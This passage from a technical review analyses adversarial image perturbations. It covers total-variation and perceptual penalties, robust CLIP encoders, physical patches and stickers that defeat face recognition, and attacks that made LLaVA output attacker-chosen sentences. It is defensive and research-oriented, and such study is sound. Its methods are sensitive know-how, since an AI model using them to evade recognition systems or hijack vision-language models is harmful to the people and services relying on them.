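- A hinge minimises L + λ·max(0, TV(δ) − τ), so it acts only above the threshold τ.

Every exact solution δ* to the TV-penalised problem also solves the constrained problem that caps TV at τ = TV(δ*). If another perturbation had no more TV than δ* and a lower embedding loss, its penalised objective would also be lower, so δ* would not be optimal. This holds whether or not the problem is convex.

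However, that τ depends on the image, so the attacker doesn't choose it. Doubling every entry of the toy gradient moves the switching points from 0.5 and 2 to 1 and 4. With λ = 0.8, the perturbation has a TV of 2 for the original gradient and 6 for the doubled one. Using a single λ across a set of photographs therefore produces smoother perturbations on some than on others, and the roughest tend to be on photographs with large embedding gradients.

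Converting a limit back to a penalty is harder. In a convex problem, some λ normally matches each limit, but the penalized problem may have other solutions too. In the toy example, a limit of 4 gives (1, 0, 1, −1), with a gain of 7. The matching λ is 0.5, where this perturbation ties with the ones at TV 6 and TV 2 and with every point on the line between those two. An attacker who gradually increases λ past 0.5 will see TV jump from 6 to 2.

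With a non-convex encoder, a TV limit may have no matching λ. Suppose the lowest losses available at TVs of 0, 5 and 10 are 1.0, 0.6 and 0. The perturbation with a TV of 5 beats the one with a TV of 0 only if λ is below 0.08, and beats the one with a TV of 10 only if λ is above 0.12, so no λ selects it, though a TV limit of 5 would. The optimiser may also stop at a local minimum. Its perturbation is then the best for its TV only among nearby perturbations, and another starting point could give a different TV at the same λ.

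The hinge penalty is less sensitive to λ than an ordinary penalty. In the toy example with τ = 2, any λ above 0.5 gives (1, 1, 1, −1), whereas an ordinary penalty reduces the perturbation to a tint when λ exceeds 2. If λ is below 0.5, the gain from exceeding the threshold outweighs the hinge penalty, and the perturbation stays at a TV of 6. Because the hinge's gradient switches on and off at the threshold, a fixed step size can make the optimiser oscillate around it.

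A hard limit on total variation holds every image to the same maximum roughness, which makes results easier to compare. But projecting onto this constraint requires an inner optimisation, whereas clipping each pixel separately enforces the box constraint.

### TarPro's objection

Shen, Quan and colleagues (2025) reject penalising the perturbation's norm in the loss. Their paper, *TarPro*, describes a tool that perturbs photographs so that image-editing models ignore instructions to make them explicit or violent but still make ordinary edits. They argue that the penalty makes the perturbation less visible but also less protective, because nothing stops the optimiser from shrinking it. They also say the penalty destabilises the optimisation of the other terms.

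TarPro instead trains a small network to produce the perturbation and uses the tanh function to keep it within 8 levels. Shen and colleagues tested this choice by replacing the network with PGD. On the HQ-Edit model, 12.3% of edits had unwanted content with PGD and 11.1% with the network. Ordinary edits also stayed closer to edits of the unprotected photograph when the network was used. Neither version had a norm penalty, so the test isn't evidence for or against the objection.

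TarPro's comparison with EditShield, one of two earlier tools it cites for using such a penalty, doesn't settle the question either. EditShield's perturbations were the most visible of all those tested, so they had not shrunk to nothing. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 11 levels, more than an 8-level budget allows at any pixel. TarPro's ratio of over 40 decibels corresponds to less than 2.6 levels. The two tools are also designed for different purposes, since EditShield is meant to disrupt every edit.

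The first half of the objection is right that a size penalty reduces displacement to make the perturbation less visible, and that a large enough λ leaves no perturbation at all. But a pixel budget, which TarPro uses, makes the same trade. To avoid uncontrolled shrinking, an attacker can use a hinge penalty, which stops reducing the perturbation once it is below the threshold.

The objection is also weaker against TV than against a norm, because a norm penalizes every change, while TV penalizes large, smooth changes only lightly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) designed posters and stickers to hide stop signs from a detector, and replacing an Lp norm with TV strengthened the attack. The norm had produced pixelated patterns that failed as the camera moved away, and the smoother patterns worked from further away. TV has this advantage because distance blurs fine detail,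 so a perturbation in an image file that nobody resizes or compresses would not benefit in the same way.

Shen and colleagues report no measurements of instability. It is plausible with a fixed λ, because the embedding loss can shrink greatly during a run while the penalty keeps its scale. Sign steps and the non-smoothness of TV can also cause it. Proximal steps or a smoothed TV address those causes while keeping the penalty.

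### The cost at each spatial frequency

A quadratic penalty makes the cost of smoothness explicit. Keep the encoder linear, drop the boxes, and maximise

g·δ − (μ/2)‖δ‖² − (λ/2) × (the sum of squared differences between neighbours),

where μ weights the perturbation's size. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = μδ + λKδ. K is the Laplacian, which replaces each pixel's value with the sum of its differences from its neighbours.

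Any perturbation is a sum of wave patterns, from a uniform tint to an almost perfect checkerboard, and the Laplacian simply multiplies each pattern by a number, its eigenvalue. The solution is therefore the gradient with each pattern divided by

μ + λ × (the pattern's eigenvalue).

On a pixel grid, the eigenvalue is 0 for a uniform tint, about 0.04 for a horizontal wave that repeats every 32 pixels, and almost 8 for a checkerboard. With μ = λ = 1, the wave keeps 96% of its strength and the checkerboard keeps 11%. Each pattern's gain is proportional to its strength, so an encoder that responds only to such waves loses 4% of the gain, and one that responds only to checkerboards loses 89%.

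Most gradients mix the two. For the toy gradient (3, −1, 2, −2) with μ = λ = 1, the solution is (1.71, 0.43, 0.57, −0.71). The second pixel has changed sign, as it did with anisotropic TV. The gain falls from 18 to 7.3, mainly because the perturbation is less than half as long. Scaled up to its original L2 length, it keeps 86% of the gain with about half the anisotropic TV. A pixel budget would limit that scaling, since the largest entry would reach the budget first.

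The norm that limits the perturbation's size also affects its roughness, even without a smoothness penalty. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested norms from L1 to L2 on several image classifiers. They set each norm's budget to cut accuracy to a third of its normal value, so the attacks were equally strong. One of their smoothness measures is how much the perturbation changes under increasing blur.

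They found that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between smoothness and sparsity (concentrating the change in few pixels). They did not test the L-infinity budget, so the result doesn't cover it. They also write that they know of no earlier smoothness measure for adversarial attacks, although Pooladian and colleagues had reported the TV of their perturbations in 2019.

### Robustly trained encoders

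Real encoders are not linear, but the calculation shows that the trade-off curve is determined by how sensitive the encoder is and at which spatial frequencies. Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images, computing new perturbations as the network changes. This changes how sensitive the encoder is, and probably at which frequencies.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE, a form of adversarial training for embeddings. For each training image, FARE uses ten PGD steps to search for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, then adjusts the encoder to shrink that distance. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to match perturbed images with the text of their correct labels.

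Schlarmann and colleagues measured the squared distance from the original CLIP embedding on 500 images, before and after an attack of 100 steps with a budget of 4 levels:

| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image | Square root, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 | 30.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2 levels | 236.9 | 301.9 | 17.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 292.7 | 335.0 | 18.3 |
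| FARE, trained at 2 levels | 32.7 | 103.9 | 10.2 |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 47.6 | 81.9 | 9.0 |

At the same budget, FARE trained at 4 levels cut the squared distance by 91% and the distance itself by about 70%. These figures do not cleanly isolate the attack's effect, because distance is measured from the original encoder's embedding, and fine-tuning had already moved the clean image's embedding by about 6.9 (the square root of 47.6). By the triangle inequality, the attack's own shift was typically between about 2 and 16. Even a shift of 16 is little more than half of the 30 that the attack achieved on the original CLIP at the same budget.

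A smaller Euclidean shift also limits attacks on text matching. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when an image's embedding shifts, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most twice the size of the shift, divided by the length of the original or shifted embedding, whichever is longer.

The effect carried over to LLaVA, which answers questions about images using CLIP's encoder. With 10,000 attack steps and a budget of 2 levels, all 150 attempts to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with the FARE or TeCoA encoders. With a budget of 4 levels, 2% succeeded against FARE trained at 2 levels and none against FARE trained at 4. With only 500 steps, the success rate against the original encoder at 2 levels fell to 59%.

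Training FARE at 4 levels lowered accuracy on clean images from 73.1% to 61.1% and raised accuracy under attack at 4 levels from 0% to 32.4%. These figures are averages over 13 classification datasets that were not used in training.

Later work mostly changes what the encoder trains on. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs robust training too, which matters when the target is a sentence. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that perturbations computed with ordinary cosine similarity can fail when the comparison text is replaced with richer descriptions, so it trains against those descriptions. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains several robust encoders together and aligns their embeddings.

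*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) returns to web images with their captions. On a mid-sized CLIP, it reports an average accuracy over 14 datasets of 56.1% on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attack budget was only 1 level, so the 33.6% is not comparable with FARE's 32.4% at 4 levels. Accuracy also measures displacement only indirectly.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested distances between images more directly. In their task, an encoder has to pick which of two images people would judge more similar to a third. An attack on the third image with a budget of 4 levels reduced one CLIP encoder's accuracy from 87.2% to 0%. After FARE training, the same encoder scored 74.3% with the attack and 90.6% without it, so robustness did not reduce clean accuracy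 on this task.

Croce and colleagues also changed a plain grey image to match the embedding of a photograph. The result was noise with the original CLIP, but showed recognisable content from the photograph with the FARE encoder. They suggest that adversarial training suppresses meaningless features and makes the encoder rely more on shape than on texture. If so, more of a robust encoder's gradient lies in large, smooth structures, and a TV penalty should remove a smaller share of the displacement. But less displacement would be available, and the changes that produce it might be easier to recognise as part of another picture.

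## Experiments that used total variation

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) introduced total variation into attacks on face recognition, using printed eyeglass frames. The attacker computes a coloured pattern, prints it, fixes it to a pair of glasses and wears them in front of a camera. The frames cover about 6.5% of the face image. Colours inside that area can change freely, so the pattern is visible, but the attacker aims to make the glasses look ordinary.

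Sharif and colleagues gave two reasons for penalising total variation. Natural images consist mostly of smooth patches, so a smooth pattern attracts less suspicion. Cameras are also unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately. For example, if one camera pixel covers a 2 × 2 block of printed pixels, it records roughly their average. A checkerboard perturbation of +40 and −40 averages to 0, while a uniform perturbation of +40 stays at +40.

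Printing also adds errors. Printing and scanning a perturbation changed its pixels by 22.9 levels on average, compared with 1.7 levels for the attack itself when it could alter the whole face digitally.

Sharif and colleagues added 0.15 × TV to the classifier's loss, along with a "non-printability score" that penalises colours the printer cannot reproduce. Three people wore the eyeglass frames in tests against two networks. The networks misidentified 80% to 100% of the photographs when the wearer only had to avoid recognition, and attempts to pass as a particular person succeeded 16% to 100% of the time. A single attack could take more than four hours on a laptop, so Sharif and colleagues did not explore the weights broadly, and their results can't show how much TV contributed relative to the other terms. They also used a classifier's loss, not one that measures a shift in an embedding.

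### AdvHat

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *ADVHAT*, joined TV to an embedding loss. They printed a rectangular sticker for the front of a hat, designed to stop ArcFace, a widely used face encoder, from recognising the wearer. The objective was

cos(φ(photo with sticker), φ(plain photo of the same person)) + 0.0001 × TV(sticker).

Each iteration digitally bends and tilts the sticker as a hat would, pastes it onto the photograph, and shrinks the result to ArcFace's input size. The attack averages the gradients over a batch of slightly different placements, then updates the sticker by a sign step with momentum. Because the sticker replaces whatever was behind it, the total-variation penalty has no photographic texture to blur.

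TV is useful here even before printing, because the sticker image has to be shrunk to fit the encoder's input. The sticker has 400 × 900 = 360,000 pixels, while the whole input has 112 × 112 = 12,544, so each input pixel the sticker covers corresponds to at least 28 sticker pixels. A resizing routine that samples one of them and a routine that averages them all will give similar results on a smooth pattern, but may give very different results on a grainy one. Komkov and Petiushko cite this stability across interpolation methods as a reason for using TV, along with making the sticker less conspicuous.

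Even with a weight of 0.0001, the TV penalty probably has a substantial effect on the objective. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the penalty is summed over three colour channels, and each pixel contributes a difference of one 8-bit level in each channel. The TV over 360,000 pixels is then 360,000 × 3/255, or about 4,235, which adds 0.42 to the objective. That is close to the change in cosine similarity that the attack was meant to produce.

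Ten people, aged 5 to 36, wore the printed stickers. For eight of them, similarity to their own embedding fell by more than 0.5 compared with wearing the same hat without a sticker. The other two were children under 10, whose similarity was already lower without the sticker. With the sticker, only one person's similarity stayed above 0.2. Komkov and Petiushko quote ArcFace acceptance thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches a system tolerates.

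Many of the stickers resembled raised eyebrows. A TV penalty favours large shapes like these, but eyebrows are also important for recognising faces, and Komkov and Petiushko made no sticker without TV for comparison. They dropped the non-printability score because it made no difference in their experiments, and they kept the TV weight at 0.0001 throughout. AdvHat is therefore good evidence that a TV penalty is compatible with a large embedding shift, but it doesn't show how much the penalty reduces that shift or improves the sticker's appearance.

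### Weights chosen by trial

Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, attacked the same encoder with patches for eyeglasses, the forehead and the nose. They used shades of grey because printers and cameras distort colour. The objective again combined cosine similarity with TV, this time at a weight of 0.001. (The signs of the cosine terms appear to be swapped in print, since minimising them as written would work against the attack.)

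They report that the TV weight, step size and momentum dramatically affected how the patch's colours carried over into real photographs, and they chose the values that worked best there. So they tried other weights, but published no results for them.

At the chosen weight, the targeted attacks gave these mean cosine similarities:

| Patch | Photographs | To the wearer | To the target |
|---|---|---|---|
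| Eyeglasses | Used in the optimisation | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Eyeglasses | New, patch added digitally | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Eyeglasses | New, printed patch | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Forehead | Used in the optimisation | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Forehead | New, patch added digitally | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Forehead | New, printed patch | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Similarity to the wearer had started at 0.65 to 0.70, and similarity to the target below 0.30. For the eyeglasses, most of the drop in similarity to the target came from moving the digital patch to new photographs. Printing lowered it by another 0.09, compared with only 0.03 for the forehead patch. Smooth patterns are meant to lose little in printing, but Pautov and colleagues had no rough patch for comparison, and the printed tests used only five photographs for the eyeglasses and three for the forehead.

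*Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural, 2021) applied TV to whole photographs. In psychology, a just noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect. The paper's method alters an image gradually and stops as soon as the network's output becomes wrong. The objective adds three terms to the network's loss: the squared L2 norm of the perturbation, a squared-difference TV of the altered image, and a "bounded range" penalty that grows as pixel values go below 0 or above 255. This penalty is a soft box constraint on the valid pixel range, and the method also clamps values outside that range.

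Adding the TV and bounded-range terms raised the average SSIM, a similarity score based on local brightness, contrast and structure, from 0.963 to 0.9998 on ImageNet and from 0.953 to 0.998 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. The comparison removed both terms together, so it doesn't separate the effect of TV from that of the bounded-range term. Akan and colleagues picked the weights by grid search. Relative to the classifier's loss, the selected TV weight was 100 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

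Some of the quality figures should also be read with caution. The paper lists peak signal-to-noise ratios of 338 to 392, which are implausible in decibels. Two 8-bit colour images of 224 × 224 pixels that differ by one level in one value have a ratio of only about 100. The largest change to any value in an ImageNet image averaged 0.0002, which is at most a twentieth of an 8-bit level on either common pixel scale. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round such a perturbation away.

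### Studies that vary the penalty

Several studies from 2026 do switch TV off or change its weight. The closest to embedding displacement is by Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*. They displayed a patch on a smartphone held near the mouth, to stop a face-recognition camera from identifying an enrolled user. The optimiser lowered the cosine similarity between patched and clean photographs under three face encoders, with or without TV. The tests used other systems:

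| Measure | With TV | Without TV |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity on Face++ | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| Similarity on MobileFaceNet | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Success against a real camera | 56% | 48% |
| Mean confidence that a face is present | 61.6 | 62.6 |

Lower similarity means a stronger attack, so the version with TV did slightly better on both encoders and against the camera. This result fits poorly with the argument in the paper's abstract that showing the patch on a screen removes the need for TV.

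The evidence is weak either way. For each version, five volunteers tried each of five patches five times, giving 125 trials. One version succeeded 70 times and the other 60. Chance could easily produce that gap, especially as trials with the same person are not independent. Both versions also passed the patch through median pooling, which keeps the middle value of each block of pixels. An isolated extreme pixel has little effect on a median, so fine grain was of limited use even without TV. Leonenkova and colleagues did not measure how the patches looked.

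If TV helped in these tests, that would not contradict the calculations of how much displacement it loses on a known encoder, because the tests used encoders that were not in the objective. A penalty can improve displacement on those encoders if the grain it removes shifted embeddings only for the encoders in the objective.

Too much smoothing can still weaken an attack. *CAAP* (2026) tested patches against palmprint-recognition models and varied the TV weight while measuring the average success rate. Success peaked at a weight of 0.00002. At larger weights it fluctuated and sometimes collapsed, mainly because of one model, CO3Net. The paper suggests that heavy smoothing suppresses the fine detail needed to disrupt recognition based on skin texture. That would agree with the frequency calculation, in which smoothing weakens the attack most on an encoder that responds to fine patterns. The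 erratic drops suggest that the optimiser had trouble too, since losses caused by smoothing alone should grow more steadily with the weight.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) chose its total-variation weight partly by how the patches looked. The patches lie on or around a car and lower an aerial detector's confidence that a vehicle is present. In preliminary experiments, weights of 1.0 and 2.5 produced patches that looked less unnatural and still attacked well, and the researchers preferred the balance at 2.5. They judged appearance themselves. They also held the printability weight fixed, so the experiments don't show how the two penalties interact.

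Image-quality scores can give conflicting results about the effect of TV. *PoInit-of-View* (2026) perturbs photographs so that software cannot reconstruct a 3D scene from them. Its objective includes a colour loss, SSIM and TV. Removing either the SSIM or the TV term slightly raised the images' peak signal-to-noise ratio and SSIM relative to the originals, but it worsened LPIPS, a distance based on neural-network features, and slightly weakened the attack.

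The clearest figures on how much smoothing weakens an attack come from a different kind of smoothing. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compressed code inside a generative model, then decodes it. Smoothing in this latent space raised SSIM from 0.614 to 0.767 but cut the average success rate on unseen classifiers from about 97% to 82%. Adding components designed to improve transfer raised the rate to 90%.

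Part of that drop in attack success may come from the perturbations being smaller rather than smoother. The peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 19.87 to 22.98 decibels, which corresponds to a fall in the root-mean-square change from about 26 levels to 18. The smoothed perturbations were therefore about 30% smaller, and smaller perturbations would be expected to fool fewer classifiers. A fair test of TV has to compare rough and smooth perturbations of the same size, as well as report the results at each TV weight.

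### TV minimisation as a defence

TV can also help the defender. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) process every image before it reaches the classifier. They randomly discard about half of the pixel values, then look for a low-TV image close to the remaining values. Their implementation uses a TV weight of 0.03. The reconstruction fills each gap from its surroundings, so an isolated adversarial change either disappears with its pixel or gets smoothed away.

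With an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, this step restored accuracy under attack to roughly 30% to 40%. Without it, the attacks had succeeded on nearly every image. Accuracy remained below the 76% the classifier reached on clean images, partly because the classifier had never trained on reconstructed images.

Guo and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers on processed images, and gave the attacker the new weights but no knowledge of the processing step. The perturbations' L2 norm averaged 6% of the image's own. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 130, that is about 8 levels per value. Accuracy was as follows:

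| Attack | TV minimisation | Random crops | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 65.4% | 80.3% |
| Single sign step | 31.4% | 49.5% | 69.2% |
| Iterated sign steps | 41.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.7% | 44.9% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 48.4% | 41.1% | 22.2% |

DeepFool repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest boundary between labels. The adversarially trained network had a different architecture and had trained on single sign steps, which explains its good result in that row. TV minimisation gave more even protection, but accuracy on clean images was about 10 percentage points lower than with the ordinary ResNet-50. JPEG compression at quality 75 was a weak defence in the same setting.

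Guo and colleagues argued that their defence was hard to attack because its output depends on random choices and the TV reconstruction is difficult to differentiate through. An attacker who knows about the defence can get around both obstacles. To handle the randomness, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws, much as AdvHat averages over placements of a sticker. To handle the reconstruction, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and backpropagate as if it had left the image unchanged, which is a reasonable approximation because the reconstruction resembles its input. Later adaptive attacks of this kind defeated the defence, so the accuracies in the table hold only against an attacker who doesn't know that the processing step exists.

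### Survival under smoothing, resizing and compression

Guo and colleagues expected TV minimisation to remove adversarial perturbations because these tend to be small and localised. A perturbation made with a TV penalty may be neither small nor localised, so TV minimisation should remove less of it.

Plain ROF denoising with anisotropic TV lowers a raised square in proportion to its border length divided by its area. This ratio is 16 times smaller for a 16 × 16 patch than for a single pixel, so smoothing just strong enough to flatten a single pixel raised by 8 levels lowers a patch raised by the same amount by only half a level.

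Resizing also preserves coarse patterns better than fine ones. Halving an image by averaging 2 × 2 blocks removes an aligned checkerboard entirely. It reduces the amplitude of a horizontal wave that repeats every 4 pixels by about 29%, but that of one that repeats every 32 by only 0.5%.

JPEG compression is less predictable. It divides the image into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step fixed for that pattern. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, the step is 8 for the block's average and 50 for the finest pattern. If the perturbation falls on a flat grey block, a uniform tint of 3 levels changes the average term by 24, exactly three steps, so it survives. A checkerboard of ±3 gives the finest pattern a strength of about 20, which rounds to 0, so the checkerboard disappears. At ±4 the strength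 is about 26, which rounds up to 50, so the checkerboard comes back stronger.

These calculations cover only the pixels. The encoder may respond differently once compression has also altered the photograph, and a pattern that survives compression helps little if the encoder was never sensitive to it. The experimental support is indirect. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, smoother posters and stickers kept working from further away, and in the smartphone study, TV had a small, uncertain advantage through a real camera. Both studies used conspicuous patches, whose strong colours tolerate much more distortion than a perturbation limited to 8 levels.

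Instead of using TV, an attacker can optimise the perturbation to survive the specific processing they expect. Zhang and colleagues did this by including JPEG compression in their optimisation against ImageBind. TV might help against several kinds of processing at once.

None of the studies above measures an embedding shift before and after JPEG compression or resizing, with and without TV, under the same pixel budget. In such a test, the smooth perturbation would probably start with a smaller shift, so it would have to keep a larger share of it to end with a larger one. If a rough perturbation moved the embedding by 10 units and kept 30% of that after compression, 3 units would remain. A smooth one that started at 8 units would need to keep more than 37.5% to exceed that.

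## Perceptual and content-aware alternatives

Total variation penalises a change equally wherever it falls in the photograph. A checkerboard of ±8 levels adds as much to TV(δ) in foliage as in a clear sky, where it is easier to see because there is no texture to hide it. A penalty strong enough to remove visible noise from the sky therefore also removes changes to the foliage that nobody would have noticed, along with the embedding displacement they produced.

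One remedy is to make the smoothing depend on the source image. Others replace TV with a measure of visible difference, or limit the perturbation to frequencies or regions where people are thought to notice it less.

### Smoothing between similar pixels

*Smooth Adversarial Examples* turns the source image into a graph that links each pixel to its nearest neighbours. A link's weight is high if the two source pixels have similar colours and close to zero if they don't. For example, the link between a sky pixel and the roof pixel beside it has almost no weight.

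Given a rough perturbation z, the method finds the smoothed perturbation r that minimises

(α/2) Σ wᵢⱼ(rᵢ/√dᵢ − rⱼ/√dⱼ)² + (1 − α)‖r − z‖².

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between pixels i and j, dᵢ is the total weight of pixel i's links, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the smoothing. The first term pushes linked pixels to change together, and the second keeps r close to z. Setting the derivative to zero gives the Laplacian step, a system of linear equations:

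(I − αW)r = (1 − α)z,

where W has the entries wᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ). A final rescaling ensures that a uniform tint passes through unchanged.

In a row of four source pixels with values 100, 100, 200 and 200, the links within each equal pair might have weight 1 and the link across the edge weight 0. With α = 0.95, a rough perturbation of (8, −4, −8, −4) then becomes about (2.2, 1.8, −6.1, −5.9). The changes are nearly equal within each pair but still jump by about 8 levels at the edge, where the photograph already jumps by 100. TV would penalise that 8-level jump as much as the same jump in a flat region.

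The formula divides each link's weight by the totals at both ends, so only relative similarity matters. If a pixel differs equally from all its linked neighbours, its links are equally weak, and the method smooths the perturbation there as strongly as in clear sky. It smooths textured areas less only where some neighbouring pixels are much more alike than others.

The attack optimises z and smooths it into r by solving a linear system before every pass through the network. This spreads the smoothing across the whole image at once. The paper also discusses adding the weighted differences to the loss as a penalty, but rejects this because each pixel is linked only to its nearest neighbours, so the smoothing would take many iterations to spread.

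The paper tested two attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with and without smoothing:

| Attack | Inception v3: success | L2 norm | ResNet-50 v2: success | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 4.91 | 99% | 9.84 |
| The same, smoothing the perturbation | 99% | 3.00 | 98% | 5.99 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 3.63 |
| The same, smoothing only the gradient | 96% | 2.10 | 93% | 4.80 |

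With Carlini and Wagner's attack, smoothing cut the average L2 norm by 39% and barely lowered the success rate, and the paper concludes that smoothness involves no trade-off. That conclusion depends on a weak baseline, because the smooth perturbations were still about two-thirds larger than those from plain projected gradient descent. An extra constraint can't make the smallest successful perturbation any smaller, so the attack without smoothing must have found perturbations much larger than necessary. Smoothing probably helped its optimiser find smaller ones.

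Smoothing made the perturbations less visible for 93% of the images, according to the paper's chosen measure, "most apparent distortion". An earlier comparison of fifteen measures had found this one closest to the judgements of a panel of viewers. The method worked less well on a photograph that was flat along stripes, because few perturbations could follow its pattern. For that image, the L2 norm rose from 6.55 to 10.32.

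Smoothing reduced the attack's success rate more on a hardened network, from 95% to 75% on an adversarially trained Inception v3. It also increased computation time from 47 to 205 seconds per image, though the researchers hadn't tried to optimise their code. All these tests used classifiers. An embedding attack could keep the same smoothing step and replace the classifier's loss with ‖φ(x + r) − t‖², but smoothing might affect how far the embedding moves differently from how it affected success against classifiers.

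### SSIM and LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in two images. If the windows have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + k) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + k)).

The factors with c compare brightness, and those with k compare contrast and structure. The constants c and k prevent division by values near zero, and are usually set to 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

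| Source patch | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky at level 200 | Checkerboard of ±8 | 0.48 |
| Foliage with a standard deviation of 30 | Checkerboard of ±8, unrelated to the leaves | 0.97 |
| Clear sky at level 200 | Uniform tint of +8 | 0.999 |

SSIM thus accounts for the difference between sky and foliage, which TV does not. Like TV, it gives almost no weight to a uniform tint in a bright area.

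LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using features from several layers of a neural network, usually one trained on ImageNet. It scales the features at each position to length 1 and squares the differences between the two images. The standard version weights these differences to fit people's judgements of similarity, averages them over positions and adds up the layers. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so identical images score 0. Values from different networks or versions aren't comparable.

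SSIM or LPIPS can replace TV in a penalty, such as L + λ(1 − SSIM) or L + λ·LPIPS, where L is the embedding loss. Either can also serve as a hard constraint, such as SSIM ≥ 0.95, or as a hinge penalty, such as L + λ·max(0, LPIPS − τ), where τ is the threshold above which the penalty applies.

Both measures compare x + δ with x, so blurring the photograph's own texture doesn't lower them as it does TV(x + δ). A hard limit on either measure has no simple projection like clipping, which is one reason to prefer a penalty or a hinge. Any of these can be combined with the two box constraints.

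### LowKey's LPIPS penalty

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) is a privacy tool that combines an embedding distance with an LPIPS penalty. People run their photographs through it before posting them, so that companies that collect the photographs can't match them to new pictures of the same person.

Cherepanova and colleagues maximise the squared distance between the original and altered photographs' embeddings, averaged over four face encoders, minus 0.05 × LPIPS. Half of the distance term uses a blurred copy of the altered photograph. Blurring removes most fine grain, so fine grain adds little to that half, which encourages smoother changes without a TV term. They judged the results slightly smoother and better looking than those from a version without blur.

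LowKey's developers tested it on two commercial services whose encoders they couldn't inspect. Amazon's service placed the right person among its 50 closest matches for 95.4% of test photographs when the stored photographs were unprotected, and for 2.4% when LowKey had altered them. For Microsoft's service, which they scored only on its closest match, the rate fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. JPEG compression of the altered photographs raised the rates only to 3.8% for Amazon and 0.2% for Microsoft.

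Protection depended heavily on the LPIPS weight. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the changes less visible, Amazon's rate rose to 17.2% and Microsoft's to 5.5%. Stopping the optimiser early had a similar effect. On full-size photographs, Amazon's top-50 rate was 94.5% after 10 steps, 59.5% after 20 and 32.5% after 50. LowKey has no fixed pixel budget, so the number of steps partly limits how much the image changes.

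At full strength, the alterations were noticeable, mainly as changed textures and spots on the skin. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to fool the best face-recognition systems without visible changes.

Their own results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from attacking an unknown encoder. A perturbation computed on one of their encoders cut that encoder's top-50 rate to 0.4%, but left another's at 53.0%. An attacker with access to the encoder might therefore need much less visible change. The suggestion that protection requires visible change is more plausible for a privacy tool, which rarely has that access. Still, a drop in protection under one penalty doesn't prove that every less visible perturbation would fail.

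### A hinge on LPIPS

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) approached the same trade-off from the defender's side in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. To train classifiers that withstand attacks stronger than those used in training, they added a term called variation to the training loss. They defined a network's variation as the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed alterations of the same image, averaged over images.

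When LPIPS defines which alterations are allowed, their algorithm is Fast Lagrangian Perceptual Variation. It searches for two altered images, x₁ and x₂, that in outline maximise

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ − λ·max(0, LPIPS(x, x₁) − τ) − λ·max(0, LPIPS(x, x₂) − τ),

where h is the feature extractor. Unlike LowKey's penalty, which applies to any LPIPS distance above zero, the hinges leave the whole allowance free.

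Variation differs slightly from embedding displacement because neither x₁ nor x₂ has to be the source. If R is the largest displacement from the source, the largest distance between the embeddings of x₁ and x₂ is at least R, because x₁ could be the source itself, and at most 2R, by the triangle inequality.

Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an LPIPS threshold of 0.5. Adding the variation term raised its accuracy under a strong LPIPS-limited attack from 2.2% to 29.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. They used the class scores as the features, so the experiment shows that the search is useful in training but doesn't measure how far an encoder's embedding can move at a given LPIPS distance. They also computed LPIPS with an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, so their threshold of 0.5 is a poor guide to thresholds for other versions of LPIPS.

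### Limiting low-frequency changes

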